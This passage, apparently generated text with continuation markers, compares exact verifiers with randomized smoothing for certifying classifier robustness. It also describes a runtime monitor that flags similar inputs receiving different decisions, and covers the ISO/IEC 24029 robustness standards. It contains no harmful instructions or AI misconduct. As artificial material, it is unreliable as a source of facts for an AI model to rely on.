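For linear support vector machines, one-nearest-neighbour classifiers and naive Bayes, a method specific to the model is better than smoothing. It is exact, applies to the original model and takes at most a few seconds. Smoothing would replace the model with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input and give a weaker guarantee, usually with more computation.

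A special verifier is also needed to prove monotonicity, or a fairness rule that covers every possible applicant, because smoothing certifies only that limited changes to one input will not change the model's answer.

Smoothing is more attractive for a large recurrent network that reads long sequences, or for a tree-structured network with a parser, if the relevant changes resemble noise and the user can run the model thousands of times. If people can use a model only over the internet, without access to its weights, smoothing may be the only way to get a certificate.

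Building a verifier also takes less work than it used to. A two-person team built Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. The team could draw on years of published methods for feedforward networks, so a verifier for tree-structured networks might take longer. Still, a small number of users is now a weaker reason not to build one.

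### Watching the model in use

If neither a proof nor thousands of runs are practical, a program can at least monitor the model's decisions. The monitor by Gupta and colleagues stores every input and output. It raises an alarm if a new input gets a clearly different output from an earlier input within a chosen distance. A bank using it for loan decisions could then ask a person to compare the two applications.

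The search is a nearest-neighbour problem with a growing set of stored points. Comparing each new input with all earlier ones is simple but becomes slow. After a million decisions about people with 20 features each, every new decision requires 20 million comparisons of numbers. Gupta and colleagues therefore also use indexes that they rebuild periodically, and divide the work among processors. Their monitor took at most a few seconds per decision for inputs of about 150,000 numbers. The network had more than 350 million parameters, but its size doesn't affect the search.

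An alarm proves that the model treats two similar inputs differently, but a lack of alarms doesn't show how it treats inputs that have not occurred. The monitor can't detect an altered input if it has never received a similar one, and the first of two inconsistent decisions has already taken effect by the time the second arrives. In the experiments, models trained for robustness caused fewer alarms but still had a considerable number of violations. Storing every patient record or loan application for comparison also creates a privacy risk.

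### Standards for neural networks only

The international series on robustness assessment, ISO/IEC 24029, covers only neural networks. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of methods. The second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO/IEC's description limits it to neural networks too. The ISO/IEC listing shows that voting on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026.

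The series covers recurrent and recursive networks because they are neural networks. It does not cover support vector machines, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes or decision trees, although exact verification is often easier for them. A developer could apply the general advice to these models, but could not cite the series as a standard written for them.
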